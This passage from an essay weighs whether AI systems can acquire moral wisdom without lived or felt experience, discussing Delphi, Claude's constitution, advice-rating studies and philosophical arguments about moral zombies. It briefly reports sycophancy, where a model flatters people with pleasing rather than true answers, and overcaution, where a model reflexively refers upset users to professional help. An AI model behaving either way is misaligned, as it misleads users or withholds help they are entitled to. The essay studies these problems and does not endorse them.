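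Training on text does not fit either description neatly. The model only has to predict the next word, not believe anything. But to predict well how a mother will explain why teasing was unkind, it has to represent which reasons go with which verdicts. Training therefore gives the model repeated practice in giving reasons, which Hills says understanding requires.

A machine that learns from human writing practises predicting what people will say. It is like a court clerk who has spent twenty years guessing a judge's prison sentences. He is nearly always right, and he has learned to add six months for defendants with tattooed necks. If he wanted to know what was just, he would count those months as the judge's mistake. As long as he only wants to predict the sentence, he has to include the judge's prejudice.

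An examiner could test all six of Hills's abilities in writing, and her list does not mention having a past or feelings. Anyone who accepts the list, and is willing to say that a model judges, has to treat the model's understanding largely as a matter for experiment. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot explain why first-person experience is important for achieving it. Critics of machine morality will welcome this argument, but experience could be important for achieving moral understanding without being the only way to achieve it.

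### What a reader brings to a book

In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, a judge is dying, and it torments him that his family and doctors pretend he is only ill. Only his servant Gerasim doesn't lie to him, and sits for hours holding up his legs to ease the pain. The young care assistant who cuts up the old man's food might read this on the bus and behave differently with a patient that afternoon. She would have concluded for herself that she should stop pretending with the dying, since nobody in the story tells her to, so Tolstoy has not given her pure testimony.

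She also brings her own experience to the book. Perhaps she once lay in bed with a fever while adults whispered outside the door, so she knows what it is like when people are kind but will not say what is happening. She can also test the book's lesson with her patient. If he changes the subject whenever she mentions his illness, she will learn that Gerasim's honesty doesn't suit everyone.

A model interprets the same story using other texts it has read, which may include hospice nurses' memoirs, letters from patients who wished nobody had told them, and a century of essays on Tolstoy. Reading a thousand such accounts might be more useful for working out when silence is kind than having had one fever. Medical students learn in much the same way, by reading case histories of other doctors' patients so that they can treat their own better, and this is an accepted part of their training.

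People write down what they think a reader needs and leave out what anyone in the room could see. A nurse's memoir may report that she sat with a man until he was ready to talk, but not how she could tell that he was ready. Aristotle's remark that experience gives people an eye seems to be about this kind of perception. Students reading case histories have seen people hesitate before speaking, so they can fill in what the author omitted. A model has to infer it from other texts with similar omissions. Nobody knows how much it can recover this way. Recordings of voices and faces would give it more evidence.

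Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, think no amount of text would be enough. They argue that wisdom unfolds through meaningful experiences and what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls resonance, a relationship in which a person and the world affect each other. In an online survey, they asked people when they perceived resonance, and the 144 who completed it gave answers that included nature, other people's feelings, conversation and personal growth. These answers show what the respondents associate with resonance, but the researchers did not ask whether a person could be wise without it. Their conclusion rests mainly on treating wisdom as a way of living rather than an ability. If they are right, living is part of wisdom itself, and reading Tolstoy does not make the care assistant wiser until she goes to work.

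### A million verdicts

The most direct attempt to give a machine people's moral judgements was Delphi, which researchers in Seattle released in 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains that they assembled 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations from existing collections and kept the verdicts exactly as paid online workers had given them. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), traces the idea to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could discover people's underlying values by collecting their verdicts on many cases and looking for patterns.

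A user typed in a phrase and Delphi returned a few words. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. On examples the researchers had held back from training, its answers matched the workers' 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 given no examples. When trained on only a thousandth of the examples, Delphi still reached 86.9 per cent. This suggests that it got much of what it needed from the ordinary text its underlying model was trained on, and that the moral examples served partly to teach it how to answer.

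Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi always agreed with the participants about whether an added detail made an act better or worse, and it agreed 74.5 per cent of the time when the comparison also counted how much better or worse. This is something like Hills's fourth ability, reaching a similar verdict from a similar reason. But people could not ask Delphi to defend its answers as they could ask a person, and its usual answer was pure moral testimony.

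Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues mention the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where a human would immediately weigh the jobs against the deaths. The workers who supplied the judgements were mostly educated white Americans, and Delphi said it was normal to eat with the left hand in India, though many people there consider it unclean.

To measure prejudice, the researchers combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights and asked Delphi about all 8,094 resulting statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them overall, and with about 6 per cent of those about wealth and social class. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. This may be partly because the original wording can also describe how things are,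 and the poor often cannot exercise their rights. Like the clerk, a system that learns to predict can reproduce an injustice without anything in it that marks it as unjust.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) finds a related confusion in the training data. Delphi labelled it bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. Similarly, whether someone should do his homework may depend on his desires, his goals or the rules, and it is an ethical question only when it depends on the rules. Someone can match verdicts to situations without distinguishing these uses of "should", but the care assistant has to distinguish them to avoid reproaching her patient for his allergy.

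Jiang and colleagues accept that the public's judgements are not enough. Rawls himself later held that general principles should correct people's judgements and sometimes be corrected by them. The researchers tried two remedies, each of which required someone to decide what the public had got wrong. They added examples about social justice, which roughly halved the disagreements about rights, and they built a version of Delphi that combined its predictions with written moral rules.

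### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the character and conduct the company hopes its models will have. The philosopher Amanda Askell leads its work on Claude's character. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to see what to do when they don't cover it. It also cares more about ethical practice than theory. It notes that many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely, and says it most wants Claude to have this skill, which resembles what Aristotle called practical wisdom.

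One reason Anthropic avoids narrow rules is that a model may learn something broader from them, as happened in the experiments where bad practice spread. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when this did the person no good, might learn to protect itself at the expense of the people it talks to. Anthropic does keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical judgements, because training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing. A person with Aristotle's practical wisdom would not need this restriction, but it would make sense even if Claude were already wise, since nobody yet has a good way of checking.

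Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, not only as an instruction that the model reads before each conversation. The model learns to predict documents about Claude and examples of the conduct the company wants, and reinforcement learning then rewards conduct that fits the character. Claude models produce much of this material, including imaginary conversations, possible replies and rankings of those replies.

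Anthropic says the human record of culture, history, philosophy and practice, which Claude encounters in its training text, is a far better ethical resource than anything the company could write. It does not claim that Claude's constitution contains the wisdom the company asks Claude to show. On this view, the constitution works like a teacher's advice to a well-read pupil about which characters in her books to imitate. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' suggestion that rewards strengthen kinds of character already present in the text, including bad ones.

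*Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, focuses more on who does the judging than on whether the method works. It calls the process of turning conflicting moral outlooks and disputes into a portable principle, a character trait or a ranked list "moral compression". Companies need to do this because they can train a model on a ranking but not on an unresolved argument. But "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict, and different groups of people mean different things by them. The study points out that Claude may refuse a harmful request or disagree openly, while other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment. Much of what looks like Claude's judgement is therefore the judgement Anthropic used when it chose the principles and examples.

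Parents also decide which of a child's objections to tolerate, so the model's judgement could still be its own. Compression could be a more serious problem. Suppose two answers to a grieving widow are almost equally good, one gentler and the other more candid, and a ranking puts the gentler one first. Unless other training preserves the reasons, a model trained on the ranking learns which answer won but not that the decision was close or what would have reversed it, and a wise adviser needs to know both.

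### People like the advice

The simplest test of a machine's advice is to ask people what they think of it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reported that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance between the two.

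Laypeople might overlook flaws that a specialist would notice, and some of the columns might have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed both problems. They used twenty columns published after the release of an older model, GPT-4, and showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. Their judges were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, none of whom knew which advice came from the machine. When the judges had to choose, they preferred the machine's advice 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent for the public, 55.5 per cent for the experts and 51.3 per cent for the students. Only the public's preference was clearly above chance, and the comparison included just eleven experts.

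A second experiment, with 642 people, tested whether knowing the source makes a difference. One group read only the dilemmas, and in 27.4 per cent of cases said they would rather ask an AI than a human expert. Another group read both pieces of advice with their sources and judged the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group, which read the same advice without the sources, did so 53.7 per cent of the time. Showing the sources therefore lowered the AI's figure by about seven points. The larger rise from 27.4 per cent is harder to interpret, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, because the first group answered a different question.

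These results make it hard to claim that machines can produce only moral platitudes. But people may like advice for reasons unrelated to its wisdom. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explained much of the machine's success in an earlier comparison between GPT-4 and undergraduates. Appiah's own explanation, which one of the researchers passed on to Knowledge at Wharton, is that the model is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". An average of what thoughtful people have said is a respectable guide to most readers' problems, since few of those problems are new, but a bad one where nearly everybody is wrong, as the staffroom was about poor pupils.

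If the uncle had rated his advisers on the evening of the songs, the niece would probably have scored higher than her mother. Relying on ratings is a particular problem with language models, because developers use human ratings to train them as well as to judge them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training a model to match users' beliefs can make it sycophantic and lead it to give answers that please people instead of true ones. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in a study of how much people like its advice.

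For four of the twenty dilemmas, people were less willing to choose the machine after reading what it wrote. These dilemmas were among the less emotional ones, such as whether one may move unattended belongings on a beach. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had told the reader what to do, while the machine's answers had stayed abstract. Four cases prove little, but practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense requires deciding what to do in the particular case, and an abstract answer does not do that.

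### The advice is fairly consistent

An adviser who recommends honesty one day and deceit the next, when nothing has changed, is unreliable even if people like both answers. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) introduced VirtueMap, a questionnaire that can test for such inconsistency. It has seven dilemmas, each with five possible responses to rank. In one, a colleague has made a mistake in a spreadsheet, and management has already praised the report. The responses range from announcing the mistake at once, through speaking to the colleague privately and quietly correcting the figures, to leaving the report alone.

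For each virtue, including practical wisdom, the researchers proposed an order from most to least virtuous and kept it only if at least 95 per cent of more than a hundred respondents confirmed it. To score a model, they give the responses 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points according to the model's order, do the same for the virtue's order, multiply the two numbers for each response and add up the products. The total, A, is 55 if the orders are identical and 35 if one reverses the other, so they convert it to a score out of 100:

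S = 100 × (A − 35)/20.

A random order would score 50 on average, and each swap of neighbouring responses away from the agreed order lowers the score by 5 points. Nine families of models averaged 90.4 for practical wisdom, which is about two swaps from the agreed order. When the same model ranked the responses repeatedly, shuffled each time, its rankings ordered 90.3 per cent of pairs the same way.

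Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos say that this is not evidence that the models have virtues. The respondents saw a proposed order and only had to agree with it, which makes agreement more likely. The researchers also told the models not to explain their answers, so the results do not show whether a model weighed the colleague's embarrassment against the consequences of wrong figures or always preferred the most moderate-sounding option. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos observe that high scores for practical wisdom fit a general preference for balanced responses. Such a preference would be unwise in some cases, for example if the spreadsheet contained doses for a children's ward.

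The models in this test also saw the same wording every time. Elsewhere, rewording has affected models' answers more. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes a *Nature* paper by Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind. The paper cites a case in which models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

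A newer test is more encouraging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant material to scenarios and asked eight models to identify the morally relevant features. The additions significantly changed how many features the models listed, but had much less effect on the moral content of the lists. People also name more or fewer considerations depending on how much time they have. The better evidence now suggests that models are reasonably consistent about what matters, even if a change of format can still alter their verdicts. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a judge can consistently let something irrelevant, such as a defendant's tattoos, affect the sentence.

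### Does the model understand?

Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Their distinction resembles Hills's contrast between doing right on instruction and doing it for the right reasons. Moral competence requires less than genuine morality, since a system could respond to the right considerations without having chosen anything for its own sake. Joshua May told UAB Reporter that talk of machines' "moral expertise" presumes a capacity that nobody yet has tests for.

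One obstacle is that models have read the usual tests and the commentaries on them, so good answers are weak evidence of moral judgement. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases in which a familiar-looking answer would be wrong. In one of theirs, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a baby, and the son will then bring up his own half-brother. A model that has read thousands of condemnations of incest might condemn this for the same reason, which would be a mistake whatever the right verdict is, because no relatives have slept together.

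Haas and colleagues also propose testing models by changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects her surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Across many such pairs, a competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day. Reasonable people in different cultures disagree about some details, so Haas and colleagues think writing the tests may require an international effort. Their paper is a plan and does not report results for any model. May does not believe that present systems are morally competent, but says that future ones might be.

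Other researchers have begun to test models' moral reasoning, with conflicting results. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored models on whether they identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them, connected them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgement and recognised when they needed more information. On the tidy cases used in earlier studies, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than those people. The first-year teacher faces a similar difficulty when a boy falls asleep in class and nothing marks this as the important fact.

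*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that pessimistic studies have overstated their case, because open-ended questions do not bring out everything a model can do. Its researchers asked leading models to write marking schemes for moral analyses, and these contained 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written schemes. That is strong evidence that models can identify which considerations bear on a case. But a request for a marking scheme signals that there is something to find, whereas a bus passenger has to notice unprompted that an elderly woman getting on may need a seat. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, as MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out, and probably also because models have improved quickly.

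Kilov and colleagues' last criterion, recognising what one doesn't know, may be the most important for wisdom. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues argue that wisdom helps people with problems too uncertain or unfamiliar for calculation, and that it depends heavily on metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. This includes noticing that one knows too little, looking for another point of view, and seeing that a usual method does not suit the case. They consider AI systems particularly weak at this and expect that improving it would make the systems more reliable in new situations. The sister showed this ability when she asked about the rent before giving an opinion on the resignation. Texts are a poor place to learn it, because a published essay usually leaves out the hours its author spent confused. Practice with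 feedback could be a better one, and the argument doesn't require that practice to be part of a life.

Models have gained much of what Hills means by understanding from the human record. They can explain verdicts, apply reasons to similar cases and list most of what matters, though less dependably when nobody has pointed out that there is a moral question. A model that could do all six things in her table, in unfamiliar cases and amid distractions, would meet the testable part of her account without any life experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of competence that also includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that present models do not have it. An examiner could ask both the care assistant and a model why the lies made Ivan Ilyich's death worse, but comparing their answers would not show whether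 either of them cared that he was lied to.

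## Does moral experience have to be felt?

The care assistant minds that Ivan Ilyich's family lied to him, partly because she can imagine how lonely it made him. Many people think machines lack this kind of feeling. If the argument from experience is about felt experience, designers cannot answer it by pointing to millions of trials or a library of memoirs. Philosophers disagree about whether a being that has never felt anything could act for moral reasons. People who lack some of the usual feelings provide some evidence on this question.

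### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, someone who can act for moral reasons and be accountable for what they do. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends, as people do, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of their work, such as choosing between job applicants.

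Véliz's central argument is that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so a zombie cannot be a moral agent. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. In Véliz's view, the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because the robot has no desire to relieve her arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. Its designers could give it a weighted list of values, but the weights would not make anything matter to it.

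Véliz argues that people test their plans in an "internal moral lab". Someone who is about to hurt another person remembers what pain is like and flinches. Remembering helps him understand what he would be doing and also gives him a motive to stop. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act morally. She rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents because she thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being able to feel.

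Some of her evidence is out of date. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that software that finds poor people for recruiters at worthless colleges cannot wonder whether this is right. A language model today may decline to write the recruiters' letters, and it may change its answer when a user gives it an argument. Training produced both responses, so they don't show that the model values anything, but her case now depends more on the claim about feeling.

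Véliz also worries that if people start blaming algorithms, the companies that build them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling a product a moral agent, but it has no bearing on whether the product is one.

### A robot without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disagrees with Véliz, who supervised Semler's doctorate. Semler imagines engineers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and argues that they could still make it a moral agent. The robot would need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, but Semler thinks none of this requires feeling.

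Intentional action requires beliefs and desires. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. A lecturer can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. On a popular philosophical account, a state is a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action, regardless of how it feels. So if a robot believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right, and helped for that reason, Semler would say that it acted for a moral reason.

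Semler describes a man who can get home quickly by a route that would injure a bystander, or slowly by one that would injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and let this change his decision. He must also be ready to decide differently if the facts were different, for example if the road were empty. People often feel the force of such reasons, but they can act on a reason that goes against their feelings.

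The concept of pain looks like a harder case. Semler replies that people have two concepts of pain, one that comes from being in pain and one they use to think about someone else's. An agent with only the second would know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. For moral understanding, Semler relies on Hills's list of six abilities, which doesn't mention feeling.

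Personal experience can also be a poor guide. Someone who has been sad may assume he knows what depression is like, and a depressed friend could fairly object. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what it is like to be one.

### Is a little feeling enough?

Véliz can accept all these examples. She agrees that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, and everybody in Semler's examples has that. The examples show that people can understand a lot from limited felt experience, but not that anyone could do so with none. Semler admits that the claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

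In reply, Semler asks Véliz's side to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how feeling a few pains could help someone understand morality in general.

Hills's distinction between knowledge and understanding suggests a partial explanation. Suppose a girl shuts her brother's fingers in a door and asks why that was wrong. Her father says that it hurt her brother. If she then asks what is so bad about being hurt, he can remind her of when she burned her hand. An agent that had never felt anything could learn that people avoid pain, that pain interferes with their lives, and that they all call it bad. But it would have to take their word for how pain feels, and that feeling is the main reason pain is bad. Many of its other moral judgements would depend on this second-hand knowledge.

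This explanation doesn't cover the whole of morality. Reading a friend's diary is wrong even if she never finds out and nobody is hurt. An agent without feelings might understand that as well as most people do, although Véliz would say it still could not care about the friend's privacy. Not knowing what being hurt feels like may also make little difference to what the agent decides. Semler, citing the philosopher Lidal Dror, argues that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more morally than exactly what the hurt felt like.

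Semler also describes a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why the act was wrong and offers to compensate the victim, but does not share the victim's distress. Semler sees no good reason to deny that the zombie is responsible. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow about remorse will think it lacks the most important thing. Semler accepts that the argument will not convince people who think emotions are central to responsibility.

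### Brain injuries in infancy

No one can build a philosophical zombie to settle the question, but some people grow up without some of the emotional capacities that most of us have. Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two young adults with injuries to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which helps people make decisions and regulate emotion. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at fifteen months. The other, a man of 23, had surgery for a brain tumour at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

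The woman seemed to recover within days. By age three she hardly responded to punishment, and as a teenager she stole, lied and attacked people. Her teachers thought her intelligent. She never expressed remorse, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man also lied, stole and assaulted people, showed no guilt, and neglected his child.

The researchers asked both patients to play a card game for pretend money. Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks without knowing what each deck pays.

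| Decks | Win per card | Total losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gained |

Healthy players gradually come to prefer the better decks, C and D, and start to sweat very slightly when considering a risky card. The two patients developed neither the preference nor this warning response, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

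Six people who had suffered similar injuries as adults also chose badly and gave no warning response. But adults with such injuries usually still know the moral rules they learned earlier, and can reason about them in a laboratory. The two patients could not do this well. When researchers asked them whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, both thought mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. Anderson and colleagues had also studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who did not generally steal or become violent.

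A later study supports this difference. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) gave simple moral scenarios to people with damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) prefrontal cortex. Those injured while growing up were more likely than comparison participants to approve of breaking moral rules or physically harming others for their own benefit. Those injured as adults rejected such acts as often as people normally do. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* compares the behaviour of those injured early with psychopathy, but notes that the typical psychopath does not have the same brain damage.

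One explanation is that emotional responses help children learn morality, and that people keep much of what they learned if those responses later fail. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that people injured later in life may cope better because they can draw on experience from before the injury. If so, feeling is causally necessary for ordinary human moral learning, but people can retain some of that knowledge without it.

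The same paper offers another explanation, that distant parts of the brain need this region in order to develop normally. An early injury might then damage much more than emotion. Both of Anderson and colleagues' patients also did badly on a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which has nothing to do with morality. Two people are a very small sample, even if their histories are remarkably alike.

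It is also unclear whether the patients lacked *felt* experience. A person may sweat without noticing any feeling. The man had outbursts of anger, and the woman's moods changed quickly and often did not suit the situation. Both evidently had feelings, but they did not learn from them what other children do.

### People born unable to feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain when they cut or burn themselves. If moral understanding required having felt each kind of suffering, these people should have trouble recognising other people's pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) compared such patients with people who feel pain normally.

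| What participants judged | How the patients compared with others |
|---|---|
| Spoken descriptions of painful situations | No difference in what they knew about others' pain |
| Facial expressions | Very similar at recognising pain |
| Videos of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted | Lower and more varied estimates of pain, with less emotional distress |

The first two results support Semler. The patients had learned what hurts other people and what a face in pain looks like, though they had felt little or no such pain themselves. If one of them worked as a care assistant, she would know that a broken hip hurts and recognize the pain in an old man's face.

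The videos show where this knowledge may fail. If the old man caught his hand in the bed rail but made no sound, she might think it hurt less than it did. That mistake matters if, as Dror allows, the amount of pain counts morally. A machine that had learned about pain only from descriptions and facial expressions might make the same mistake with a patient who doesn't complain.

Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy tended to judge others' pain as more severe, whereas empathy made no such difference among people who feel pain normally. In a 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and two colleagues, patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire also showed more activity in regions that help people take another's perspective. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers thought these patients might be using emotional perspective-taking because they could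 not simulate the sensation of pain. In the Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Marco Loggia, a researcher who was not part of the study, suggested that a man may use the same regions to understand menstrual pain.

Both philosophers can use this result. Semler can say that the patients had another way to learn about pain. Véliz can reply that this way also depended on feeling, since the patients with more emotional empathy did best. The patients could presumably also feel fear and grief, so they already had the basic sense of good and bad feelings that she thinks is enough.

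### Knowing what is wrong and not minding

Psychopaths usually feel physical pain, but they show little guilt or sympathy. Véliz uses them to answer the suggestion that algorithms will become moral agents once they are intelligent enough. Some psychopaths are more intelligent than most people and can report what others consider wrong, but she thinks they have no moral convictions of their own. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that some may feel too little to have moral emotions.

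Semler thinks the same people may understand morality and simply be bad. They are often good at working out what others feel, even though they don't share the feeling. If they are not moral agents, the reason could also be their wider difficulties in governing themselves rationally.

An early experiment seemed to support Véliz's view. Most young children can tell that hitting somebody would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because of a rule. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals did not make this distinction, while ten other patients did. Oddly, the psychopaths were too strict, treating both kinds of act as wrong regardless of the rules. Blair suspected they wanted to show they had learned to behave.

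In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl made this strategy useless by telling 109 prison inmates how many acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, then asking the inmates to pick out those acts. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, but those with higher scores on two components, emotional deficits and antisocial behaviour, tended to do somewhat worse. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld likewise found only weak relations between psychopathy and moral judgement.

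People with unusually little guilt or sympathy can often tell which acts are morally wrong. It is harder to establish whether they understand why, since sorting a list of acts requires little more than knowing which ones are considered morally wrong. A language model could probably sort the list too, but this would not show that it cared what happened to the victims.

### What human cases cannot settle

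All the people in these studies were conscious. Those who could not feel pain had other feelings, the patients with brain injuries could be angry, and psychopaths can enjoy a meal. The studies therefore compare people with many feelings to people who have somewhat fewer, or whose feelings affect them differently.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions about a machine that feels nothing. The success of people who cannot feel pain doesn't show that an agent could do without feeling altogether, just as the fact that a person can live with one kidney doesn't show that people can live with none.

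The failures are no easier to interpret. The children with prefrontal injuries had human brains, which normally use emotion to learn about other people, and the injuries disrupted that process. An engineer need not design a machine to rely on that process, so the children's failures are not evidence about whether a machine could learn without it.

### What could replace a feeling?

Feeling plays at least three roles in moral life. People learn from it, it may be part of what they understand, and it moves them to act. A substitute for feeling that works in one role may not work in another.

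The role of feeling in learning could be the easiest to replace. In the card game, a program without feelings that kept a running average of what each deck paid would learn to choose C and D more often, which the two patients never did. Anderson and colleagues suggest that patients might learn social knowledge through other brain systems if therapists found a different balance of rewards and punishments.

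But the experimenters had already decided what each card paid. When a girl pinches her brother and feels bad because he cries, she learns that something is wrong even if no adult tells her. A reward signal would have to respond to other people's distress in a similarly wide range of situations. Designers might build one from a network that recognises distress in voices and faces. Véliz objects that such signals are only proxies for moral reasons, and that a machine trained never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Human sympathy carries the same danger, since a father who can't bear his daughter's tears may keep putting off her injection.

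A reward signal does not explain what is wrong with pinching, so a machine would need something else to understand this. It might have an internal representation of emotion, such as a pattern of activity that appears when it has evidence that someone is afraid and that influences what it does next. This pattern would be much like the concept people use when they think about someone else's fear. With it, a machine in the care home might infer that a patient has gone quiet because he is frightened, and sit with him. The machine could also correct some mistakes about silent patients by learning how people later rated the pain of similar injuries.

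A machine could represent fear without being afraid, however. If experiencing suffering is part of understanding why it is bad, no representation could replace that experience, just as no amount of reading about war makes a historian a veteran. Semler would say that the machine lacks only some richness of understanding. Better performance by the machine would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether felt experience is a necessary part of moral understanding.

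Véliz and Semler disagree most about motivation. Training can give a machine a steady tendency to help people, and Semler would accept a desire that functions as one without any feeling. Véliz thinks a machine has "drives" only in a figurative sense, because it feels no pull.

A nurse at the end of a double shift may be too tired to feel anything for her patient but still check his morphine because he is in pain. She seems to act for a moral reason, and Kant would have thought especially well of her. Véliz could reply that the nurse cared about her patients yesterday and knows what pain is. So the example shows that a person can act for a moral reason without feeling anything at that moment, but it leaves open whether someone who had never felt anything could.

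Semler also points out that most philosophers reject the view that people always act for their own pleasure. If people can do what is right whether or not it makes them feel good, moral motives don't have to aim at a feeling. But a motive can aim at another person's good and still depend on the ability to feel. A mother who gets up at night to feed her baby isn't seeking pleasure, but she might not get up if she felt nothing for the baby.

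Semler suggests that an agent without consciousness might have more desires for other people's good than for its own, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying selfish desires. But whether it does depends on how designers train it. The selfish agents in BridgeWorld kept their food to themselves, presumably without enjoying it.

### Are present AI systems conscious?

As of 2026, researchers have no generally accepted test for machine consciousness. Language models can describe feelings fluently, but they learned to do so from human descriptions, and developers also train them in how to talk about themselves. Their reports are therefore weak evidence for or against consciousness. Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves open whether Claude has some kind of consciousness. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms can feel, and thinks feeling may require a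 body, with a heart that beats faster in excitement.

Semler and Véliz agree that existing AI systems are not moral agents. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis completed in January 2025, Semler argues that AI systems lack beliefs and desires and have only minimal moral competence. Newer models' success at listing and applying moral considerations is some evidence against the claim about competence, but it does not show that they have desires. Semler also thinks that a machine that became a moral agent without consciousness would still be unsuited to some roles in the moral community.

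If Semler is right, developers could make a moral agent by improving what machines can do, but if Véliz is right, the machine would also have to be able to feel. At present, nobody would know how to tell whether it could.

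## Is reliable moral behaviour enough without wisdom?

The manager of a care home that is short of staff needs to know whether a machine will treat the residents decently, and cannot wait for someone to invent a test of machine feeling. Many designers think this is the only question they have to answer, so they aim for functional morality and leave genuine morality to philosophers. They can accept the argument from experience in all three senses of the word. Even if a machine needs practice, a past and feelings to be genuinely moral, one without them might still treat the residents well.

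### The case for good behaviour

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends this position for language models. He assumes that they have no moral understanding, and accepts that a well-behaved model is like an actor playing a virtuous man, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous man would do. He answers the charge of moral fakery by arguing that people often reach moral verdicts by intuition and construct their reasons afterwards. He also points out that companies already use these systems. If the only standard is one that no system can meet, nobody can use it to tell better systems from worse ones.

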